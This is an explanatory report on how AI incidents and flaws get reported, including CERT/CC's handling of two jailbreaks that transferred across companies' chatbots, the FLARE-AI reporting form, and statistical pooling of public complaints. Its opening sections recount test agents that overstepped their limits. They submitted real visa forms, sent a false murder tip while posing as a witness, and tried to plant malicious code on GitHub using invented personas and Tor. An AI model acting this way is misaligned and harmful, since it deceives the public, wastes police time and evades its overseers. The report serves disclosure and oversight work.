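In two other cases, an Anthropic model used a public website much as a person would, and the organisations running the websites apparently did not recognise it as an AI.

In the first case, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), it filed one in May and the other 19 in August. The State Department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered, and said its systems were never compromised.

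Anthropic itself found the applications, reported them to the government and disclosed them publicly in October, when the first was about five months old. The department routinely receives incomplete visa forms, so its staff had little reason to suspect an AI agent.

In July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police something potentially more harmful, an invented murder tip. The model was testing its ability to use randomly selected websites when it came across a public site for tips about unsolved murders. It presented itself as someone who might know about the case, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

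Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule requiring companies to report incidents within days of discovery wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic would have needed to check its test records sooner. The police already had the tip but couldn't tell where it came from, and investigating it could have wasted officers' time or led them to an innocent person.

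Other government sites were involved too. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that Anthropic's agents tried to gain access to a range of government sites.

### A test by the UK government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered another incident in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times on several models. In 10 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

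In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test computer through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code soon afterwards and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted, and published its account on 4 August.

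AISI says, correctly, that it identified the behaviour through its own procedures, but someone on GitHub had almost certainly become suspicious first. The agent edited its earlier activity after people challenged it in public, so it must still have been running at the time. They could see a suspicious contributor but had no way to know it was an AI model in a British government test.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' filters, so the case is weak evidence of how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. It is better evidence of what outsiders can catch, because people who already review strangers' code for work or as a hobby caught the bad code without knowing anything about its author.

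| Case | First observer | First affected party told | Delay | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face's automated monitoring | Hugging Face, which knew of the break-in but not its source | One week from the end of the break-in to learning the source | OpenAI's message about stolen credentials |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | US government | About five months from the first application to public disclosure | Direct report from Anthropic |
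| False murder tip | Anthropic | Philadelphia police | Over two months from the tip to the notice | Direct notice from Anthropic |
| Malicious code on GitHub | Probably a project maintainer, then AISI's monitoring | GitHub | At most seven days from AISI's alert | Direct notice from AISI |

In each case, the organisation running the agent discovered the agent's connection to the break-in and contacted the people affected. None of the victims is known to have identified the source first and reported it through a developer's form or a government portal. Even Hugging Face, which had unusually good evidence, could only announce that an unknown AI had attacked it.

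### Depending on companies to disclose

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has worried about how much the public depends on AI companies to disclose their own incidents. In these cases, the companies did disclose them. OpenAI accepted responsibility one day after connecting the two investigations. Anthropic disclosed visa applications that nobody else seems to have noticed. It also announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, which PBS reported in July. According to Constantin, Meta disclosed a similar breakout.

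Anthropic also looked for more incidents. It searched the records of its past tests for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that search flagged. According to Anthropic, the review found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Outsiders could not have run this search, and a company determined to hide its failures would have had little reason to run it.

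The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for relying on companies than it seems, because Hugging Face had already published. If it hadn't, OpenAI would probably still have contacted it about the credentials, since OpenAI's own alert led to them. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have told the public as quickly, or at all.

The visa applications are better evidence of good faith, but they also show why Adler's worry is reasonable. If Anthropic had missed them or kept quiet, the public would probably never have found out. Nor can anyone tell from a list of incidents that companies disclosed how many others they left out.

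Companies also decide how much to explain. In a follow-up letter on the website of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, the signatories ask whether anyone at Anthropic or its evaluation partner, Irregular, saw unusual activity before 23 July, and whether anyone kept and reviewed network logs. They had asked Anthropic the first question on 10 August, and write that its response didn't address it. Members of Congress can press for an answer in public, but a hacked organisation might have to sue to get one.

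The companies' record in 2026 gives outsiders a reason to trust them to disclose some embarrassing incidents, but no way to check. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and voluntary disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting was supposed to reduce this dependence, but it revealed none of the incidents.

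### Which reforms would help an outsider?

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
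6. Encourage frank, early reporting by testing safe harbour arrangements.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these deal with what developers tell governments and would help outsiders only indirectly. Covering internal tests would close the gap OpenAI identified in California's law. Including near misses could bring in cases like the rejected code on GitHub, but the maintainer would benefit only if the public could report near misses too. A safe harbour might persuade a developer to admit a mistake sooner, but a victim would want to be sure it didn't also block compensation claims.

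Being able to tell whose agent is responsible would help outsiders most directly. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July that the agents were OpenAI's, it could have asked OpenAI to stop them that day, a week before the companies made the connection. Philadelphia's police could have discarded the tip or called Anthropic if they had known the source.

The simplest version would be a label on an agent's web traffic that names its developer. That might have worked for the visa forms and the murder tip, where the model used public websites normally. It would work less well against an agent that hides. AISI's agent used Tor and invented people, and OpenAI's agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. Attackers could also fake a label to blame an innocent developer, unless websites could reliably verify it.

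Developers could instead log what their agents do on the internet and tell victims who ask whether an agent was theirs. The victim would send times, network addresses and other traces, and the developer would search its logs for them. This can work even when the agent has disguised itself, if the agent doesn't control the logs. But neither method would identify someone running a downloaded model on their own computer, which was one of the two explanations Hugging Face had considered.

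Logs can be searched only if someone has kept them, so the recommendation to preserve data is nearly as useful. The two companies could match their investigations because OpenAI had saved the files from the agents' storage account. OpenAI also copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by then the agents had enough control of OpenAI's systems that they could have altered the messages. Wijk and colleagues thought extensive changes were unlikely but couldn't rule them out. Many of the transcripts were also missing small parts.

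Hoefer notes that the voluntary federal guidance from October already calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. Those records need to last because outsiders may discover a problem late. If a police department learns in December that a tip from July was false, a developer that deletes its test records after three months can't tell the department whether an AI agent sent the tip.

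Independent investigation would help a victim who has evidence but can't make the developer examine its own side. The investigators would need the power to ask when the developer's staff first noticed the problem, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR left out. The victim should also be able to submit its own questions. Hugging Face, for example, might reasonably have asked why OpenAI let its tests continue after the alert on 27 June.

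## How could one report reach every company affected?

Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, but a researcher who finds a flaw in a chatbot usually knows which company made it. Reporting gets harder when the same trick also works on other companies' chatbots, which AI researchers call a transferable flaw. Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* that these flaws occur because developers often train their models on similar data or build them in similar ways.

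The researcher may then have to tell a dozen companies. Anthropic's disclosure policy of February 2025 asked anyone who found a vulnerability in several AI services to send each company a separate report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms for a dozen reports could take a day or more. Longpre said in a talk titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that people who find a flaw tend to tell nobody, email one company, or post it on social media before someone else does.

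### How the software industry does it

Software companies have dealt with shared bugs for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has acted as a coordinator since 1988, sets out its usual steps in CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*:

1. A researcher reports a vulnerability privately and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case.
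3. It contacts the company responsible and passes on the details.
4. It plans to publish a notice 45 days after it first tried to make contact, or on another date agreed with the researcher.

The wait gives the company time to fix the bug before attackers hear about it, and the deadline stops the company from keeping it secret indefinitely. AI companies also set deadlines when they find bugs in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of 30 days for the more severe bugs and 45 for the rest, or less if a patch comes out sooner.

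Cases with many companies are harder. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists some of the ways they go wrong. For example, the companies may have incompatible disclosure policies, or the people involved may not know about every product that contains the faulty code.

### Two jailbreaks, seven companies

CERT/CC has already tried this process on AI flaws that carry over from one system to another. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques, reported by David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle, that got chatbots to ignore their safety rules. One worked on eight companies' services and the other on seven, with almost the same wording each time.

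CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its notice on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but Microsoft isn't on the published list of companies notified.

CERT/CC wrote that various companies had responded and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But it printed a statement only from DeepSeek, which considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a weakness in the system's architecture. It recorded that it had received no statement from the other six companies. Two people had warned seven companies through one organisation, but readers of the notice couldn't tell which companies had fixed anything.

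### What carries over to AI

Private notice and a deadline work poorly for many AI flaws, but they work fairly well for a serious jailbreak, because publishing it on the first day would give it to people who want to misuse it.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) sensibly treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do harm, and a specific fix is feasible. This covers traditional hacking weaknesses and a few failures of a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the two agree on longer. If the flaw may transfer to other systems, Transluce may also warn other developers and the platforms that host the affected systems.

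For sycophancy, manipulation and other problems with a model's behaviour, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. This makes sense because some faults, such as the note-taking product's garbling of medication schedules, are of little use to attackers. Doctors who knew about that fault would check the notes more carefully, so 60 days of silence would mainly protect the company.

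People also disagree about whether developers can fix jailbreaks within a deadline. Google has said that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Reporting and fixing that many one at a time would take far too long, so developers would have to fix whole classes.

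A behaviour that several models share may not count as a flaw at every company. Under the approach in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, reporters compare what a model does with what its developer has promised. Suppose two models invent the same legal citation. A company that advertises its model for legal research would have to accept the report, but one that has ruled out legal advice could reject it.

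Even in software, the case for secrecy has weakened. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers can now find most bugs by asking their own language model, so keeping a report confidential protects users less than it used to. Valsorda, who formerly led the security team for the programming language Go, thinks the bottleneck is now working out which bugs are real. This is a good argument for short deadlines on bugs in public code. It applies less clearly to closed models, whose inner workings attackers can't read, although jailbreaks built from public techniques suggest that many attackers don't need to.

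### Models that anyone can download

When a software company fixes a bug, it can send the fix to its users. The developer of an open model can release a better version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded and usually doesn't know who has them. A report that goes only to the developer may therefore protect hardly anyone for months.

Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to reach the whole supply chain, including data providers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. For an open model, each recipient can do something different:

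| Recipient | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Correct the next version and warn users | Change copies already downloaded |
| Website that distributes the model | Post a warning or remove the download | Reach people who downloaded it earlier |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Add filters or switch to a corrected version | Protect people who run it elsewhere |
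| Company with a product built on the model | Change its instructions, add checks or change models | Correct the model for others |
| Person running a private copy | Update it or stop using it | Find out about the flaw, unless someone publishes it |

A public warning is the only way to reach people with private copies (the last row), but it also reaches people who want to exploit the flaw. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold details that would mainly benefit malicious actors, especially for open models that nobody can patch. For a dangerous jailbreak, it is probably best to tell the developer, the main distributors and the largest hosting companies privately first, and later publish a description that leaves out the working prompt. There is little reason to delay a public warning about the garbled medication schedules.

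The person reporting the flaw can't be expected to know every company that uses the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a system in which organisations subscribe to tags at a coordination centre. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity. The hospital's software supplier could subscribe to the model its product uses and hear about problems other customers had found. This would help companies that keep track of their models, but few hobbyists would sign up.

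### A form, a reward and a switchboard

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, made three proposals for getting flaw reports to the right people.

Longpre and Appel want everyone to use a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name any policy the flaw breaks, and carry tags that help staff set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears, for example "three failures in 150 runs".

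They also want developers to run broad disclosure programmes, with safe harbours for researchers and bounties for flaws that aren't traditional security bugs. Longpre says in his talk that Google alone paid researchers $12 million in one year for finding problems in its software, while most kinds of AI flaw had no rewards.

Bounties are poorly suited to flaws that affect several companies' products, because each company pays for reports on its own products and sets its own conditions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties for biological jailbreaks require a secrecy agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second company. A researcher who needs the money may therefore have to leave other companies uninformed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 requires no such agreement and expressly lets people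 report the same jailbreak elsewhere, but it doesn't pay.

The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and deal with companies that want more time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade each jailbreak's severity on a common scale, pay bounties from a fund the companies supply, and publish how long each model took to fix. The shared fund would deal with the conflict over bounties, since one payment could cover a flaw in five companies' models. A common scale would help because companies currently grade reports themselves and can gain from calling a jailbreak minor. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks.

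The two plans differ on anonymity. Longpre and Appel want people to be able to report to companies anonymously, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to check who submitters are. Identity checks seem reasonable for someone reporting a method of getting weapon instructions but would be excessive for someone reporting a biased answer.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues released as a demo on 1 July 2026, turns the standard report into a website and does part of the coordination centre's job. Suppose a researcher has found a jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and nobody has misused it yet.

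1. **Three opening questions.** The researcher answers no to existing harm, yes to possible misuse and no to child sexual abuse material, which makes this a vulnerability report. Other answers about harm and misuse lead to a report of a real-world incident, a security incident or a hazard.
2. **The affected systems.** The researcher selects the models. Contact details are optional.
3. **Conditional fields.** Because someone could misuse the flaw, the form asks about possible attackers. Someone reporting an accidental wrong dose wouldn't see those questions. The form also shows links to the selected companies' policies, in case the flaw breaches one.
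4. **Required and optional details.** Only six fields are compulsory, out of as many as 30. They cover basics such as the system, the kind of flaw, its effects and a description. The researcher can add steps to reproduce it, failure rates, and a session identifier that helps the company find the conversation in its logs.
5. **A report without a stored copy.** FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so the researcher can download the report and send it by hand or not at all.
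6. **A machine-readable file.** The report uses JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can tell a model's name from a description of harm. A recipient's software can then sort the report or convert it to another format without anyone retyping it.
7. **Routing.** FLARE-AI selects recipients based on the models and the kind of flaw. These can include developers, coordinators, security agencies and incident databases. The researcher decides which of them should get the report.

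Longpre and colleagues give the number of required fields as six to eight in the appendix to the FLARE-AI paper and as six elsewhere, so some reports may need slightly more than six.

Routing by model works well for this researcher but poorly for the patient with the garbled note. She can answer "unknown" when the form asks for the system, but then FLARE-AI has no model name to help it find the developer. Even if she names the note-taking product, someone still has to know which model it runs on. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through the supply chain, such as those that survive when another company adapts a model.

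### Thirty fields or six

The researcher with the jailbreak might also want to tell CERT/CC, which could look for the same problem at other companies. Without FLARE-AI, that means four forms:

| Form | Required fields |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | 8 to 9 |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 |
| CERT/CC | 13 |
| **All four** | **30 to 31** |
| **FLARE-AI** | **6** |

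FLARE-AI saves more work with each additional recipient, because a fifth or tenth company adds no new form. But the comparison overstates FLARE-AI's advantage. Longpre and colleagues counted the fields before Anthropic reorganised its reporting in May 2026, and the number of fields is only a rough measure of effort. The hardest part is usually working out how to reproduce the flaw, and a researcher can do that once and paste the result into all four forms.

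The six fields may not be enough for the recipients either. CERT/CC requires 13, and its staff may have to ask for whatever is missing. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up.

A shared form also doesn't change what each company accepts. OpenAI and Google exclude most jailbreaks from the bounty programmes in the table, so they could reject the researcher's report even if it is perfectly formatted.

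### Plenty of advice, no trial

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the design of FLARE-AI. Fourteen were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The rest came from safety groups, incident databases, coordinators, bounty platforms and similar organisations. Some security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

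Their advice improved the form. The "policy violations" field became "potential policy violations", because the original label seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. The form now has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society, after academics pointed out that sycophancy that looks minor in one conversation may do serious damage across millions of them.

Longpre and colleagues haven't shown that FLARE-AI works better than the existing forms. They plan to study whether people report more flaws with it, whether companies sort the reports faster, and whether the reports reach more of the affected companies, but they haven't measured any of these. They also haven't shown that it leads to more fixes, which matters most.

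A fair test of FLARE-AI would be quite simple. Organisers could randomly assign researchers with a known transferable flaw to report it through either FLARE-AI or the companies' own forms, then record how many companies each researcher reached, how long it took and what the companies did. The consultation can't replace this test, partly because most participants were specialists. A form that suits a security researcher could still be too difficult for someone who doesn't know what a model version is.

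### Who receives the reports

At its launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them, and Zhu and colleagues wrote that delivery was "not fully active". For other recipients, the demo produced a file and a list of places to send it. The paper says several organisations have committed to connect, but FLARE-AI can't deliver reports to them until they do.

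Carnegie Mellon University announced in July that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC handles vulnerability cases. CERT/CC staff will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a software vulnerability, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

CERT/CC is probably the most useful first connection for FLARE-AI, because it can contact companies that have no link to FLARE-AI. No AI developer appears to have announced since then that it takes FLARE-AI reports directly. Until the large developers do, the researcher may still depend on CERT/CC to pass the single report on to them, and CERT/CC can turn down a valid report if the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.

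### A target for attackers

A database of flaws that companies haven't fixed would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI avoids much of it by not keeping the reports.

Each organisation that receives a report keeps a copy, so a jailbreak report sent to ten organisations could leak from the least secure of them. Hugging Face helped develop FLARE-AI and has a security team, but OpenAI's agents were still inside part of its systems for a weekend in July. Longpre and colleagues plan to limit this risk by sending the full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

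A full coordination centre would have to store reports to track each case until publication, but it could keep less than it receives. For a jailbreak that reveals weapon instructions, it could keep the model's name and the type of attack and leave the working prompt with the developers. The risk of a break-in also has to be compared with what happens now, when some people post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them.

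### Rivals with secrets

Companies may not want to tell competitors about a flaw, even when their competitors' systems have it too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't currently tell how much they use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish this.

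FLARE-AI bypasses this reluctance by letting the reporter notify all the companies at once, but a reporter who has signed a secrecy agreement is still bound by it. The companies also have a new worry, because a report that lists every affected model shows each of them where its rivals are weak. The routing software could send each company only the part about its own models, with a note that the flaw is transferable, while a coordinator keeps the full list.

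### Too much for small developers

Large companies can connect their systems to a machine-readable feed, while a small developer may have one person reading email. Longpre and colleagues concede that their design may favour larger organisations.

Recent experience in open-source software suggests that even good reports would create a serious workload. Daniel Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty early in the year because of fake reports. By October, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), few reports were fabricated, but people using AI tools were sending large numbers of plausible ones, often duplicates, and each took hours or days to assess. Some open-source maintainers have stopped accepting AI-generated security reports, according to *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026).

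Easy routing would multiply the time companies spend on mistaken reports. If a mistaken report takes half a day to check, sending it to twelve companies wastes six days. A coordinator that checked each report before forwarding it would waste only its own half day, which is a strong argument for having people screen reports before they reach the smaller companies. The coordinator could also group duplicates and limit how many reports it sends at once. Anthropic already aims to pace its own reports to what software maintainers can handle.

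Someone would have to pay those people. One option is a fund from the large developers, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest for bounties. Without that money, the checking would fall to coordinators such as CERT/CC, which already decline some valid reports for lack of time.

### Reports that nobody answers

A report can reach every affected company and still achieve nothing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

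Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because acknowledging a report creates evidence that they knew about the danger, which could help someone sue them later. This is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence of it, and a company would also stay silent if nobody checked the mailbox.

In software, the threat of publication gives companies a reason to respond. The same threat should work for AI flaws that a company can fix and would be embarrassed to see made public. It works less well for a dangerous jailbreak in an open model, because the coordinator may not be able to publish enough to pressure anyone without helping attackers. Publishing each company's response times, without technical details, would be safer and would have answered the question that CERT/CC's 2025 notice left open.

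Sending a report to several organisations also makes it harder to ignore, because a company can't later deny receiving it if a coordinator has a dated record of delivery. From January 2027, that record could also help show when a developer's deadline for notifying New York or Illinois began. But most flaws don't count as critical safety incidents, and no state law will require companies to reply to reports of those flaws.

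## Can many small reports from the public add up to evidence?

One complaint about a garbled medication schedule proves little. The patient may have misremembered, the doctor may have misspoken, and the fault may be too rare for an engineer to reproduce. But if thirty patients complain within three months and most of them take tablets every other day, their complaints are evidence of a fault that none of them could have demonstrated alone.

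Health agencies have used reports from the public to look for dangerous vaccines and drugs for decades. Dai and colleagues want to do the same for AI through what they call aggregated individual reporting, in which an organisation collects many reports about one system over time and tests them for a pattern. They know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for an AI system.

### Four things to settle first

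Such a scheme needs an affected population to send reports, an administrator to collect them, an *evaluated system* (the product the reports are about), and a condition that triggers action. For the note-taking software, the hospital could be the administrator and take reports from patients as well as doctors. It could decide in advance to warn its doctors and contact the supplier if one kind of medication schedule appears in complaints twice as often as expected.

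Complaint systems often lack a trigger for acting on patterns across reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, and the bank must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from such a pattern. A customer may get an answer about her own loan while the bank goes on treating other people the same way.

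An administrator can watch for a specific harm or read the reports for surprises. Members of the same team took the second approach with a real AI note-taking product at a hospital system. They grouped doctors' written comments by similarity and found types of error that could affect patient safety. This approach can reveal a problem that nobody expected, but it doesn't show whether a cluster of complaints is larger than chance would produce.

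### What a surplus of reports can prove

The number of genuine reports about a system depends on three things:

expected reports = people exposed × rate of harm × probability that a harmed person reports

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, and 10,000 of them (10%) belong to one ethnic group. A nonprofit receives 400 reports of unfair refusals, of which 100 (25%) come from that group. There are at least three possible explanations for why the group's share of reports is larger than its share of applicants.

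| Explanation | Group: rate of harm | Group: chance of reporting it | Others: rate of harm | Others: chance of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank harms the group more | 10% | 10% | 3.3% | 10% |
| The group complains more readily | 5% | 20% | 5% | 6.7% |
| The bank harms the group much more, and the group complains less readily | 20% | 5% | 3.3% | 10% |

In every row, the group files 100 reports and everyone else files 300. The surplus therefore shows greater harm only if the two sets of applicants have similar reporting habits. If the group is less willing to complain than other applicants, the surplus understates the harm, and if it is even more reluctant, there might be no surplus.

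Nobody can work out these habits from the reports alone. But Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a companion paper, show that the administrator doesn't need exact figures, only a limit on how different the habits could be:

relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of applicants) ÷ *b*

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all applicants. The letter *b* is the largest factor by which the group's reports per harmed person could exceed the average. Here the group's share of reports is 2.5 times its share of applicants. If it files at most 25% more reports per harmed person than average, *b* is 1.25 and its relative risk is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2. If it might file 2.5 times as many as average, the minimum relative risk is 1, and the reports are no evidence of extra harm.

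The nonprofit and the bank are then arguing about the size of *b*, and they could narrow their disagreement by surveying a sample of refused applicants.

Random mistaken reports make a real pattern harder to see, but they don't tend to create a false one. Suppose another 400 people complain without good reason, and 40 of them come from the group, in proportion to its share of applicants. The group's share of complaints then falls from 25% to 17.5%.

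An organised campaign can create a false surplus of reports from one group. Suppose the honest reports show no surplus, with 40 out of 400 coming from the group. If 100 campaigners then file reports falsely claiming to be members, the group's share rises to 140 out of 500, or 28%, and any statistical test would flag it. Dai and colleagues compare this danger to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product's page with hostile ratings. The administrator can ask for an application number and check a sample of reports against the bank's records. It should also treat a surplus as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

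The calculation also depends on knowing that the group makes up 10% of applicants. US lenders have to publish data on mortgage applicants, but an outsider has no such figures for a chatbot's users, and even the developer may not know their age or ethnicity.

Collecting these details puts privacy at risk, since a person's age, sex, ethnicity and hospital may be enough to identify them. But leaving them out limits what researchers can test. The US vaccine reports that the companion paper analyses don't record ethnicity, so the researchers couldn't test for differences by ethnicity. One reasonable compromise is to ask for broad categories, such as an age band, and store them apart from the written account. The test for unfair lending needs only the categories, so the analyst who runs it doesn't need access to names or written accounts.

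### Why repeated checks need a different test

An administrator that wants to catch harm early will check the reports every week, but an ordinary significance test is designed for a single check. If the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten evenly spaced checks as reports accumulate raise the overall chance to about 19%. Someone who kept checking indefinitely would almost certainly get a false alarm. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 115 groups and no real differences between them, about six would look suspicious at the 5% level on the first check.

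A sequential test keeps the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the administrator looks. One of the methods in the companion paper works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the nonprofit starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. It wants to know whether the group's share of reports is more than 20% above its share of applicants, which means more than 12%. Each report from the group multiplies the pot by 1.88, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.88. If the group's true share is exactly 12%, the bet is fair:

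0.12 × 1.88 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 1

In a fair game, a pot of £1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10. A nonprofit that accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm at £10. If it watches ten groups, it keeps ten pots and waits until one reaches £100. Suppose 20 of the first 80 reports come from the group. The pot is then worth:

1.88^20 × 0.88^60 ≈ £142

So the nonprofit could raise the alarm after 80 reports instead of waiting for all 400. The researchers' actual method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. It takes longer to flag a small group than a large one with the same relative surplus, which is a drawback if the people most at risk are a small minority.

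Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided the reports into 29 groups by age and sex, then fed them in in the order the US vaccine system had received them in 2021. Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. With the threshold set at twice a group's expected share of reports, the betting test would have flagged them on 23 March, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

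The result is promising, but the researchers knew which illness to look for. They point out that doctors had already published case studies of myocarditis by early 2021. An administrator watching for hundreds of possible side effects would have needed stronger evidence before raising an alarm about any of them.

Their second trial used 2019 mortgage records from three of the largest US lenders. The records show who was refused, but nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt for their income. When they assumed that financially healthy people were more likely to report a refusal, the betting test took an average of 638 reports to find a group with a 20% surplus. The groups it found first were, on average, 1.7 times as likely as other applicants to be refused despite a healthy level of debt.

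The researchers also tried assuming that people in poor financial health report most. In one setting, a quicker, less rigorous test then flagged groups whose true risk was only 1.05 times the average. The betting test needed over six times as many reports but found groups at 1.71 times the average. A quicker test is therefore not always better, because it can flag groups that report more but don't suffer more harm.

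### Reporting systems that already run

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is the closest working model. CDC, the public health agency that helps run it, says in *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* that anyone can report a health problem after a vaccination, even if they are unsure of the cause. Health workers and manufacturers must report certain events. A report doesn't mean the vaccine caused the problem, and VAERS warns on its website that reports often lack details and sometimes contain errors.

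*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) compares VAERS reports with rates from a separate monitoring programme to estimate how many cases the system misses. VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine, and between 12% and 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

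These wide ranges are more troubling than the low figures. VAERS received reports of 13% of anaphylaxis cases after an ordinary flu vaccine but 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Even if the true risks were equal, a comparison of raw reports would have made the pandemic vaccine look nearly six times as dangerous. Publicity about the pandemic may have made doctors more alert. A newspaper story about a faulty note-taking product could also multiply complaints without any change in the product.

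VAERS also shows that an administrator can miss evidence in reports it already has. Dai and colleagues think VAERS could have confirmed the myocarditis risk to young men sooner if someone had broken the reports down by age and sex.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs MedWatch, which accepts reports about drugs and medical devices, voluntary from patients and doctors and compulsory from manufacturers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the agency's central database, so an open form doesn't guarantee much public use. But drug reports have exposed serious dangers. In 2001 Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug cerivastatin after the FDA received reports of 31 American deaths from muscle breakdown, a far higher rate than for similar drugs.

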